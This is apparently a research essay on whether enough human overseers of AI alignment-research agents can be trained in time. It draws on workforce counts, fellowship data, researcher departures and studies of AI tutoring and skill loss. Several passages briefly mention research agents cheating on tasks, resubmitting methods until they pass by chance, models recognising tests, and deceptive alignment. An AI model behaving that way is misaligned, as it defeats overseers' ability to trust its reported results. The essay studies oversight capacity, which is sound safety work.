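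The tasks had clean scores and quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly. When agents work without a visible score, an overseer has to check the agent's test as well as its result.

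TasteVal does not cover choosing which problems to work on, and evidence on AI's judgement within a project is mixed. In the comparison described earlier, Anthropic's best model usually suggested a better next step than the researcher, but the comparison covered only cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 occasions when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI adviser could save researchers some wasted weeks, but they would need enough judgement to recognise when to ignore its advice.

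## How many qualified people exist and how long they take to train

The company in the earlier example needed 80 overseers at first and 1,280 a year later. The most detailed public count of the field, from September 2025, found about 620 people worldwide working full-time on technical AI safety. Probably fewer than half of them could do an overseer's job, and those who could already had other work.

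### Counting the field

The count comes from a list of 70 technical organisations, 68 of them still active. Its compiler found them with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff at each from its website. A second list covers 45 organisations in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, with 489 people. Together the lists include about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022.

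The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would number about 750 people in September 2026 and about 1,100 in September 2028. Nobody seems to have published an equally thorough count for 2026. Projections like this can miss by a lot; the same compiler's earlier growth curve predicted 484 people for 2025.

The list has errors in both directions. It includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. But a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The researcher also pointed out that many academics and Chinese groups work on safety without belonging to anything that calls itself an AI safety organisation. The figures of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI also look low.

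No one has counted overseers separately from junior researchers, but years of experience give a rough upper limit on their number. Only about 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022, so at most about half of the 620 had been in the field for more than three years. Some of those people won't have developed good judgement, and some newcomers will already have it from decades in another science.

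Another clue is how many people already supervise newcomers. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs people entering the field with experienced researchers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, its largest cohort so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Anyone who can supervise a newcomer's project can plausibly judge a research agent's, although some of the mentors work on policy. Many good researchers don't mentor for MATS, and some of them apply but are rejected. MATS accepted 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme, and at that rate 100 mentors would have come from about 370 applicants.

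An estimate of 100 to 300 potential overseers therefore seems reasonable. A company that needed 80 of them would be seeking between a quarter and four-fifths of the world's supply, which is spread over dozens of companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies. Neither piece of evidence shows how many of these people could judge an overall safety assessment, which is harder than supervising a project.

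### Ways into the field

The slowest route is a doctorate, which usually takes three to six years. The 2025 count includes about 130 people in university groups. Even if all of them were doctoral students on five-year courses, only about 26 would graduate each year. Many more people finish doctorates in neighbouring parts of machine learning. Some graduates then apply for a fellowship. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) shows the share of applicants with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then dropping to 8% in the fifth. Part of the drop may come from a change in how the form recorded education, since the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%.

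Fellowships are now the usual way into alignment research. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a first full-scale cohort of 31 fellows and 7 mentors, who spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. MATS accepted a third of applicants that year. For summer 2026 it accepted about one in 18, making about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants. That programme ran from June to August, and some fellows could stay on for six months or more. MATS (2026) has since added a ten-week autumn cohort, which makes three cohorts a year. MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

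The Anthropic Fellows Program started even smaller, with a planned pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work with Anthropic researchers for six months. The programme now lasts four months, and Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. If most of the 200 have finished, about 70 have joined, which is more than the 2025 count of Anthropic's entire technical safety staff. Applicants need neither a doctorate nor machine learning experience. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in economics and policy, and in making machine learning systems run faster, so not all fellows are potential overseers.

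AI safety fellowships should produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about three times the number of people in the technical field, even though many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At 21% growth, the field adds only about 130 people a year, so most of these graduates can't be moving into technical jobs at the organisations on the list. Some will complete more than one fellowship, some will go into policy, and others will take safety jobs that the count misses. Even so, the gap is too wide for a shortage of people with a few months' training to be what limits the field's growth.

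Short courses reach more people, but completing one is weaker evidence of what a person can do. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-built reference site, 37% of people trained by the course provider BlueDot work full-time in AI safety. Some of them may have already been in the field, and an introductory course is not meant to teach anyone to judge research.

People also transfer from other machine learning work, as OpenAI hoped they would when it recruited for Superalignment. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the leading AI companies mostly use their own engineers to fill jobs putting safety methods into production. These engineers already know the company's systems and have learned to make a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this because it requires a production model.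 Internal transfers may therefore supply people to oversee production models faster than any fellowship.

Experienced people from outside the industry have a harder time. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side, describes one candidate who went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post. Posts still stay empty for months, partly because some employers would rather have a vacancy than hire the wrong person. Most of these were not research jobs, so the evidence about overseers is indirect. But the deadline has to cover recruitment as well as training. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first agents that need close supervision and the arrival of hundreds of new researchers, so an eight-month hiring process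 would leave one month for training.

### When a newcomer's judgement becomes reliable

Programmes publish how many of their graduates find jobs and write papers. These figures don't give the training time, *T*, because a graduate can hold a job and write papers under close supervision without being able to judge anyone else's work.

MATS (2026) has better evidence in its analysis of how it selects fellows. In each of four cohorts, mentors rated only about 25–35% of fellows as high quality, and the share hardly changed even when MATS changed how it chose people. These ratings don't establish who is competent to be an overseer, since an excellent fellow may still need years of practice and an average one may improve. But the share rated as high quality is a more relevant success rate than the 75% who found work in the field.

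Three months may not even be long enough to find out who has succeeded. Organisations told MATS that projects of this length often fail to show which researchers are truly independent and which do well only under close supervision. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

A typical successful path might be a three-month fellowship, a six-month extension and a year in a job under a senior researcher. That adds up to 21 months, close to the two-year apprenticeship assumed in earlier examples. This is a guess based on how people's careers tend to go, and an experienced researcher might be much quicker. Newcomers are unlikely to manage it regularly in six months, because after three months employers can't yet tell whether someone can work independently.

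It is also hard to predict who will learn. A coding test predicted who MATS would admit but had no relation to how mentors later rated them. In three cohorts, everything in the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. This is partly because MATS admits only strong applicants, who differ less from each other than applicants in general. An organisation that trained people in a hurry would choose from a similar group, and its teachers would have to train many people who never became good enough.

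People in the field also disagree about what MATS fellows should learn. One critic complains that by the end of a recent programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS disputes this and thinks fellows' technical ability has risen. It says most mentors now look mainly for people who can carry out research, and many believe newcomers can learn strategy on the job. The critic's concern looks more important for training overseers than it did a few years ago. Chen and colleagues' agents can already search for methods without human suggestions, but somebody still has to know which failures are dangerous. MATS itself expects mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over experiments.

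### The shortage of teachers

Employers' hiring priorities have begun to change. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, found that the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced experimentalists to work through a backlog of experiments. Employers in the late 2025 interviews still wanted such people, but most of the technical organisations expected to place more value within two years on people who can open up a new line of research. They also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed generated code that juniors often accept. If the same holds for research, agents increase the demand for experienced people and reduce the number of junior jobs where people used to gain experience.

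The scarcest people are senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can take on only a few juniors before supervision suffers. Organisations without spare supervisors hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. This makes it harder for juniors to become senior. Newcomers also seem to learn most from supervision. In an earlier survey by MATS, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme.

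However, a shortage of mentors does not always limit intake. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and only 1.2 in 2026, so its mentor numbers have grown much faster than its fellow numbers. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, presumably because they don't find enough suitable applicants. Some large organisations told MATS that they could have absorbed more staff but weren't allowed to increase their headcount. Supervision seems to be scarcest after the fellowship, when newcomers need a year or more of guidance in a job.

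Hiring other staff could ease some of the pressure on senior researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, but argues that project managers and executive coaches can do it well without being great researchers, provided they know some safety research. They could take over planning and personnel problems, which would give senior researchers more time to teach, but they couldn't do the technical teaching themselves, such as showing a trainee why an experiment's control condition is wrong.

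### People who leave

The field also loses people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is leaving the industry altogether. Coxon was not an alignment researcher, so the field lost a potential overseer rather than a working one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company.

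David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, had skills closer to an overseer's. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Such a report brings together evidence from many teams, much as an overall safety assessment does. He blamed a culture that moves from launch to launch with too little care, while OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Few people at an AI company growing this fast have seen several generations of its models.

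Others have moved to jobs that still use their skills. Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's scalable oversight team, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he is joining the evaluation organisation METR because he thinks competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels also left Google DeepMind in September. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and went to METR too, according to 刘 (2026) in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*.

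Benton and Engels remain in the worldwide count, and they may still judge some of the same models, since METR is one of the four organisations that assess OpenAI's systems on site. But their former employers have to replace them. If 20 of the 80 overseers in the earlier example left to become outside evaluators, the remaining 60 would each have to review for 33 hours a week instead of 25, or leave a quarter of the work undone. They would also have less time to train replacements. However, the 20 who left could check the company's claims without depending on it for their salaries.

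In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges many more people to make this move, arguing that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. But he says time and people are in short supply at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and at similar groups. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so it may be held back less by a lack of money than by a lack of experienced staff. If Bengio's appeal succeeded, companies that plan to rely on their present staff would lose some of them.

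### How fast overseers could multiply

A simple model shows how quickly training could enlarge the supply. Suppose that there are 100 overseers. Each spends a quarter of their working time training two people, half of the trainees succeed, and the graduates immediately start training others on the same terms. Each round of training then adds as many overseers as there were before. In general, if a fraction *p* of the trainees succeeds and training takes *T* months, the number of overseers after *t* months is

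100 × (1 + 2*p*)^(*t*/*T*).

If training takes six months and *p* is one half, there are 200 overseers after six months and 400 after a year. If training takes two months, there are 800 after six months (three rounds of training) and 6,400 after a year (six rounds).

Teaching also leaves overseers less time to review. While everyone teaches, 400 overseers review as much as 300 would full-time. The original 100 review as much as 75 would, slightly fewer than the 80 that the company in the earlier example needs on its first day. The table compares the remaining capacity, in full-time overseers, with that company's demand, which doubles every three months.

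| Training time and success rate | Overseers after 6 months | Capacity left for review | Overseers after 12 months | Capacity left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, half succeed | 200 | 150 | 400 | 300 |
| 6 months, all succeed | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| 2 months, 30% succeed | 410 | 307 | 1,678 | 1,258 |
| 2 months, half succeed | 800 | 600 | 6,400 | 4,800 |
| *Overseers needed* | | *320* | | *1,280* |

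Six-month training produces too few overseers for the company even if every trainee succeeds. Two-month training produces far more than the company needs if half of the trainees succeed, but slightly too few if 30% do, which is about the share of MATS fellows whom mentors rate highly.

If demand doubles every *D* months, the supply keeps pace only when

*T* ≤ *D* × log₂(1 + 2*p*).

If demand doubles every three months (*D* = 3 months), training can take at most three months if half of the trainees succeed, and about two if 30% do. Even if every trainee succeeds, the limit is under five months. Late training is much easier if demand grows more slowly. If demand doubles every year and half of the trainees succeed, training can take a full year. If training takes 21 months, as estimated from the career path above, then at the same success rate supply can keep up only if demand doubles every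 21 months or more slowly. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI help could shorten training enough to change this.

Departures have a smaller effect in the model. If 10% of the overseers left during each six-month round, after training their successors, there would be 361 after a year instead of 400. Losing most of its best teachers at once would slow a company's growth in overseers much more, because fewer people would be left to train the next group.

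The model is optimistic in other ways. It assumes new overseers are good teachers from their first day, although MATS's interviews suggest that supervising others is the rarest skill. It also assumes there are always enough suitable recruits. To reach 6,400 overseers within a year, the original 100 and their successors would have to train 12,600 people, almost six times as many as applied to MATS's largest cohort.

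## Whether AI help can make someone a competent overseer quickly

AI help would have to make people learn seven times as fast to cut training from the estimated 21 months to the three that a fast-growing company can allow. Even if demand for overseers doubled only once a year, AI help would have to shorten training by about 43%.

AI will probably speed up some parts of training more than others. Suppose a trainee spends 7 of the 21 months learning facts, methods and tools, and the other 14 developing judgement. An AI tutor that halved the time for the first part would reduce the total to 17.5 months. Even if the first part took no time, the trainee would still need 14 months. The trainee could therefore meet the three-month limit only by developing judgement much faster.

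### Why judgement may take years

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in close to a quarter of the time. On this view, each person able to lead research pursues a different direction, because there are very many directions and people's intuitions differ. Good support might double a leader's speed, but adding a second leader hardly speeds up the first. One researcher who holds this view tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue a single direction together, and none worked.

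A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose that each direction takes between 10 and 30 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. One researcher then needs 20 years on average. If *n* researchers each follow a separate direction, the average wait for the first success is

10 + 20 ÷ (*n* + 1) years,

which is 14 years for four researchers and 12 for nine. Four researchers who stacked perfectly would need only five years. Without stacking, no number of recruits could bring the wait below ten.

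This argument is about people who lead research, but many overseers would do work that can be divided. Thirty reviewers, for example, can read a sample of papers about thirty times as fast as one. The argument matters more for choosing research directions and making the overall safety assessment. If leaders rely on intuitions that even other leaders don't share, they may also struggle to teach those intuitions to trainees.

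The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more directly concerned with newcomers. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that they drift towards problems that are easy to work on, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results. Because he feels he is making progress, he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

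Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. But funders can easily see Bob's results and can hardly measure their importance. If the same thing happens across the field, most of the people who stay will resemble Bob. Wentworth adds that newcomers who glimpse a hard problem often see no way to start, turn back to an easier one within seconds, and justify this afterwards.

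A hurried training programme could make this worse. Its staff would have a few months to judge each trainee, and tangible results are much easier to judge than understanding, so they would probably pass Bob and might fail Alice. As an overseer, Bob might then approve the same kind of research from agents.

Yet Alice might be the better overseer. An overseer only has to notice when nobody is solving the hard problem, and Alice learned to do that in a few months. Alice is fictional, so her progress isn't evidence of how fast real people learn. But Wentworth's argument is mainly about the skill of making progress on hard problems, and an overseer may need less skill than that.

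Wentworth also assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and he acknowledges that many researchers disagree. He has tried to train people and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". He has in mind roughly the level of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He reports that physicists who grasp the hard problems tend to see ways to approach them right away. If he is right on both points, overseers need years of technical study, but not necessarily in alignment. A company could recruit physicists late and still benefit from the years they spent on physics.

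Another researcher is less hopeful and says that people apparently need years to work through wrong preconceptions and bad ideas before they understand the problem at all. The main reason given is poor feedback. People can usually tell when an AI has become more capable, but they have a much harder time telling whether it would keep pursuing the same goal if it became much smarter. This is one person's experience, and the researcher advises against giving it much weight.

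Teachers could shorten those years by telling newcomers which ideas are wrong, but people in the field often disagree about that. *Most People Start With the Same Few Bad Ideas* includes a guess that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with alignment. A reader replied that these are reasonable directions, although each is a whole research topic and not yet a solution. Training an AI to help with alignment is also the basis of the OpenAI and Anthropic plans described earlier. A human or AI tutor can't reliably correct a trainee's answer while experts still disagree about it.

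### Formalising problems

David Africa gives a more recent account of which skills are scarce. In March 2026, he forecast in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model. He thinks formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, holds up most research programmes. For example, researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. To formalise this worry, someone has to define deceptive alignment precisely enough that others can write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing.

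Africa expected AI to make people about twice as effective at formalisation, mainly by acting as a sparring partner, with no sudden leap before about September 2027. He thought setting research direction would be the last skill AI took over. He argued that as technical work becomes easier, people with these two skills become more valuable, and that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement others' ideas.

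He admits that the quantitative evidence on formalisation is thin. Since then, Jaffe and Sherburn have found that AI chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts on tasks with a score, so some kinds of research taste may not stay scarce for long. But their tasks specified the question in advance, and formalisation involves working out what the question is. Africa also allows for surprises, such as a tool that quickly turns a formal definition into testable predictions. That would make formalisation much easier to check, and presumably easier to learn.

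His estimate of a twofold gain applies to people who already have good judgement. An experienced researcher can ask an AI for twenty ways to formalise a problem and recognise the one that captures what matters, but a trainee still has to learn how to choose between them.

### Scientists from other fields

These doubts apply much less to experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents ran short training runs and compared scores. A good scientist from another field already knows many of the questions to ask about such work, such as whether there was a proper control, how much results vary between identical runs, and whether the researchers tried 150 things and reported the best. Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest experts began by measuring the noise, a habit they could have learned in any experimental science.

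Even ordinary science involves conceptual judgement. In one example from neuroscience, an alignment researcher wanted to know how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both numbers. The researcher concluded that the shorter time instead measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between the cells. To see this, a reader has to suspect that the experimenters were wrong about what they had measured.

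Good scientists are often suspicious of results in the right places, at least in fields they know well. A neuroscientist, for example, knows that chemicals diffuse. An overseer of alignment research has to know that a model may recognise a test, or that an agent may resubmit the same method until it succeeds by chance. An experienced scientist could probably learn a list of such traps within weeks. Learning to spot traps that aren't on the list would take longer, and Wen and colleagues' agents cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted.

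Recruits of this kind also have a track record. A scientist who has run a laboratory for ten years has already shown that they can work independently, which a three-month fellowship often can't reveal. Several months may be enough to train such people to review experiments, although nobody seems to have measured this. If so, late training would be plausible for much of the review work. It would help less with the overall safety assessment, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better-trained judges would be enough in any case.

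### What AI tutors have achieved

Some of the strongest evidence for AI tutors comes from a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, compares a purpose-built AI tutor with a class in which students worked through problems together and got feedback from the teacher. The trial covered two groups of students and two lessons. Students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time. Miller and Kestin later described the gain as approaching one standard deviation. A full standard deviation would lift a student from the middle of a class to about the 84th percentile.

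The tutor had good material. The broadcaster KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and that its instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The physics was also long settled. An alignment tutor could have equally good notes on statistics, on how developers train models, or on known ways of cheating, but not on questions that divide the experts who would write the notes.

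AI tutors can also teach practical skills outside the classroom. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants, compared AI tutors with human experts in teaching surgical skills in simulations. Expert raters scored the AI-taught learners slightly higher, by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), though the reviewers had low certainty in this result. Even if AI tutors only matched experts, they would be useful in a field that is short of teachers. Students may not want to learn from an AI alone, however. In one of the earlier trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students in the AI group said they would prefer to have both AI and expert instruction.

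Suppose, in the earlier model of training, that AI tutors let each overseer train four people in the hours that two used to take, but training still lasts six months and half of the trainees still succeed. Each overseer would then produce two new overseers per round of training, as many as if both of the original two trainees had always succeeded. That was still too few for the company, so training also has to get shorter.

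AI tutors have done much less in ordinary use than in the Harvard trial. *One Click Away* reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Giving pupils access raised their maths results by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as practising on Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message in 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt.

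Adults who have won a place on a competitive fellowship would presumably make more use of a tutor. It is less clear that they would learn more just because AI had improved, as the just-in-time assumption might suggest. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed anything that the older version couldn't do. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might make more difference when teaching research judgement, because current research would demand more of the tutor than coursework does.

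### When the assistant does the work

People often learn less when an AI can do the task for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand secondary school pupils practise maths either without AI or with one of two assistants based on GPT-4. Pupils whose assistant worked like ordinary ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems than pupils without AI. When the researchers took the assistant away, the same pupils scored 17% lower than those who had never had one.

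The other assistant gave hints designed by teachers and was meant to protect learning. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the later harm. But according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils who used it did no better on the final test than pupils who had practised alone. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both assistants worked very well.

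Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar test with working adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they asked 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

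The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to an overseer's job. Programmers without AI had more practice at this, since the median one ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
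|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

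The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores may reflect differences between the people more than how they used the assistant. Still, the lowest scorers repeatedly asked the assistant whether the work was right, much as a hurried reviewer might. People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI.

A larger experiment found the same pattern with a newer model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the largest, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more on their own. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. The difference was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and appeared after a session of about 15 minutes. A smaller trial had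 found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, but that was probably too high, because the researchers' method of excluding weak participants removed more of them from the group without AI.

In the larger trial, 61% of the people with access to GPT-5 reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants had again chosen how to use the AI themselves, but the result fits older education research summarised in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). Learners who ask for just enough help to continue on their own tend to learn more than those who ask someone to complete the next step.

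Knowing that AI help can undermine learning doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from over-using it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess club students trained with an AI tutor for three months. All of them received automatic tips at important moments. Half could also ask for the best move whenever they liked, and by the end they were doing so every three or four moves. Their play improved by 30%, while the students who got only automatic tips improved by 64%. The gap was still there weeks later. In interviews, students who asked for too many moves said they knew it was bad for their learning, and strong players over-used the option too.

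Everyone in the chess experiment had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI help is better than no help. It does suggest that a training programme should control when even able, motivated people get AI help. That may be difficult. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning.

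Learners also tend to ask for feedback at the wrong times. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask an AI to analyse games that had gone well, but only analysis of their failures improved their later play. An overseer in training would probably learn most from feedback on the flawed reports they had approved, but might be less inclined to ask for it.

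### Skill with and without the assistant

All these studies distinguish how well someone performs with an AI from how much skill they keep without it. Companies mostly see performance with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned, while controlled experiments measure learning only on a small scale. A company that judged its trainee overseers by how many reports they reviewed, or how often they agreed with an AI reviewer, could easily think that a two-month course had worked.

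Needing AI help matters little for coding, searching the literature or running a statistical test, as long as overseers always have AI at work and can check its results in some other way. It matters more when an overseer has to judge whether AI systems deserve trust, because the assistant may be a copy or a close relative of the system that did the research.

Suppose that an AI assistant catches 80% of serious flaws and a skilled reviewer working alone catches 50%. If they miss flaws independently, together they miss 10%. An unskilled reviewer who accepts the assistant's verdict misses 20%. The skilled reviewer still catches half of the flaws that the assistant misses because it has the same blind spot as the agent that wrote the report, while the unskilled reviewer catches none of them.

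An AI's approval is also harder to check than its criticism. If it points out a missing step in an argument, a reader can usually check whether the step is missing, but to confirm that the argument has no gaps, the reader has to look for them independently. A trainee who asks an AI tutor to assess their review has the same problem, because the tutor's approval looks the same whether the review is sound or contains an error the tutor didn't mention.

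For these judgements, an overseer needs skill that remains without the assistant, but they may still be able to build it while training with AI. The chess players who received tips only at chosen moments kept their larger gains, and the programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code learned about as much as those who had no assistant.

### Practising research judgement

None of these trials taught people to evaluate research. They cover fractions, school maths, introductory physics, chess, surgery and a programming library, and most lasted minutes or weeks. People learned less when AI did their thinking in several quite different subjects, so the same is probably true of research. The gains from tutoring are less likely to carry over in full, because the tutors taught subjects in which somebody knew the right answer.

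Research agents may help in a way that these trials didn't test. Judgement develops slowly partly because scientists wait so long to find out whether they were right. With agents running the experiments, a trainee could read 20 experimental designs a week, predict each result in writing, and see the outcome a few days later. In twelve weeks they would make 240 predictions. A doctoral student who finished one experiment every two weeks would need more than nine years to get as much feedback. The trainee would also have to commit to their own answer before being shown one, which the ordinary chatbots in the experiments didn't require.

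Agents could also write reports with hidden flaws for trainees to find, as Carlsmith suggests for philosophical papers. Such practice might considerably shorten the fourteen months of learning judgement, at least for experiments. But trainees would practise only on flaws that somebody knew how to plant and on predictions that an experiment could settle, so they might become excellent at predicting scores without learning whether the scores measure anything important.

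A fellowship could test the idea fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign half of its fellows to this kind of practice, then ask all the fellows several months later to review unfamiliar reports without AI. The test would need about 126 fellows, 63 in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That is slightly more than MATS's largest cohort, so two cohorts would be plenty. The test would be most useful if some of the reports contained kinds of flaws that nobody had practised on.

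### The loss of junior tasks

Most of today's experienced researchers began with work that agents now do. They wrote code that failed, ran experiments that went wrong and had to find out why. Most employers paid for this work because they needed the results, and junior researchers learned by doing it. If an agent produces the same results for a few dollars, employers no longer have a reason to give the work to beginners, who then lose the training it provided.

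There is only indirect evidence that this is already happening in AI research, such as falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours for failing experiments. A related concern involves Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with open-source software projects. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI disrupts this route into the profession and makes mentors more important. The difference in errors between Shen and Tamkin's two groups is consistent with this worry. Shen and Tamkin also expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people even less to do.

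Economic theory suggests a more mixed effect. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger, later reward. In their model, AI helps people with little skill succeed but prevents them from learning by doing, and it can make the short project more tempting. Under some conditions, though, the researcher acquires more skill with AI than without it. The model shows that AI doesn't inevitably reduce learning, but it can't establish how often it does.

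Some of the lost practice may not matter. Shen and Tamkin think that remembering the exact syntax of a programming language will become less important as AI writes more code. An overseer probably doesn't need to have spent months formatting data. Practice at working out why an experiment gave a strange result matters more, because an overseer does something similar every day with the agents' results.

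An organisation could keep such tasks as exercises. Suppose a trainee spends 500 hours running and repairing experiments by hand. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, 500 hours would cost $75,000 for a researcher and $2,000 for an agent, so the exercise costs about $73,000 more than having an agent do the work. For 80 overseers the extra cost is under $6 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The training time is harder to reduce. At 40 hours a week, 500 hours take twelve and a half weeks, almost all of the three months that the fast-growing company can allow for training.

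## Whether there would be time, staff and institutions to train them

An organisation that trains overseers late must fit the training into the critical period, which runs from the arrival of research agents good enough to matter to the arrival of systems too capable for people to oversee. The time available for training, *W* in the earlier inequality, may be much shorter than this period, because the first important decision that present staff can't handle could come long before it ends.

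Hand-off could also come before overseers are trained. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan to hand research over to agents once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task. If agents became impossible to oversee before they met that standard, people would have to stop development or trust research they couldn't judge.

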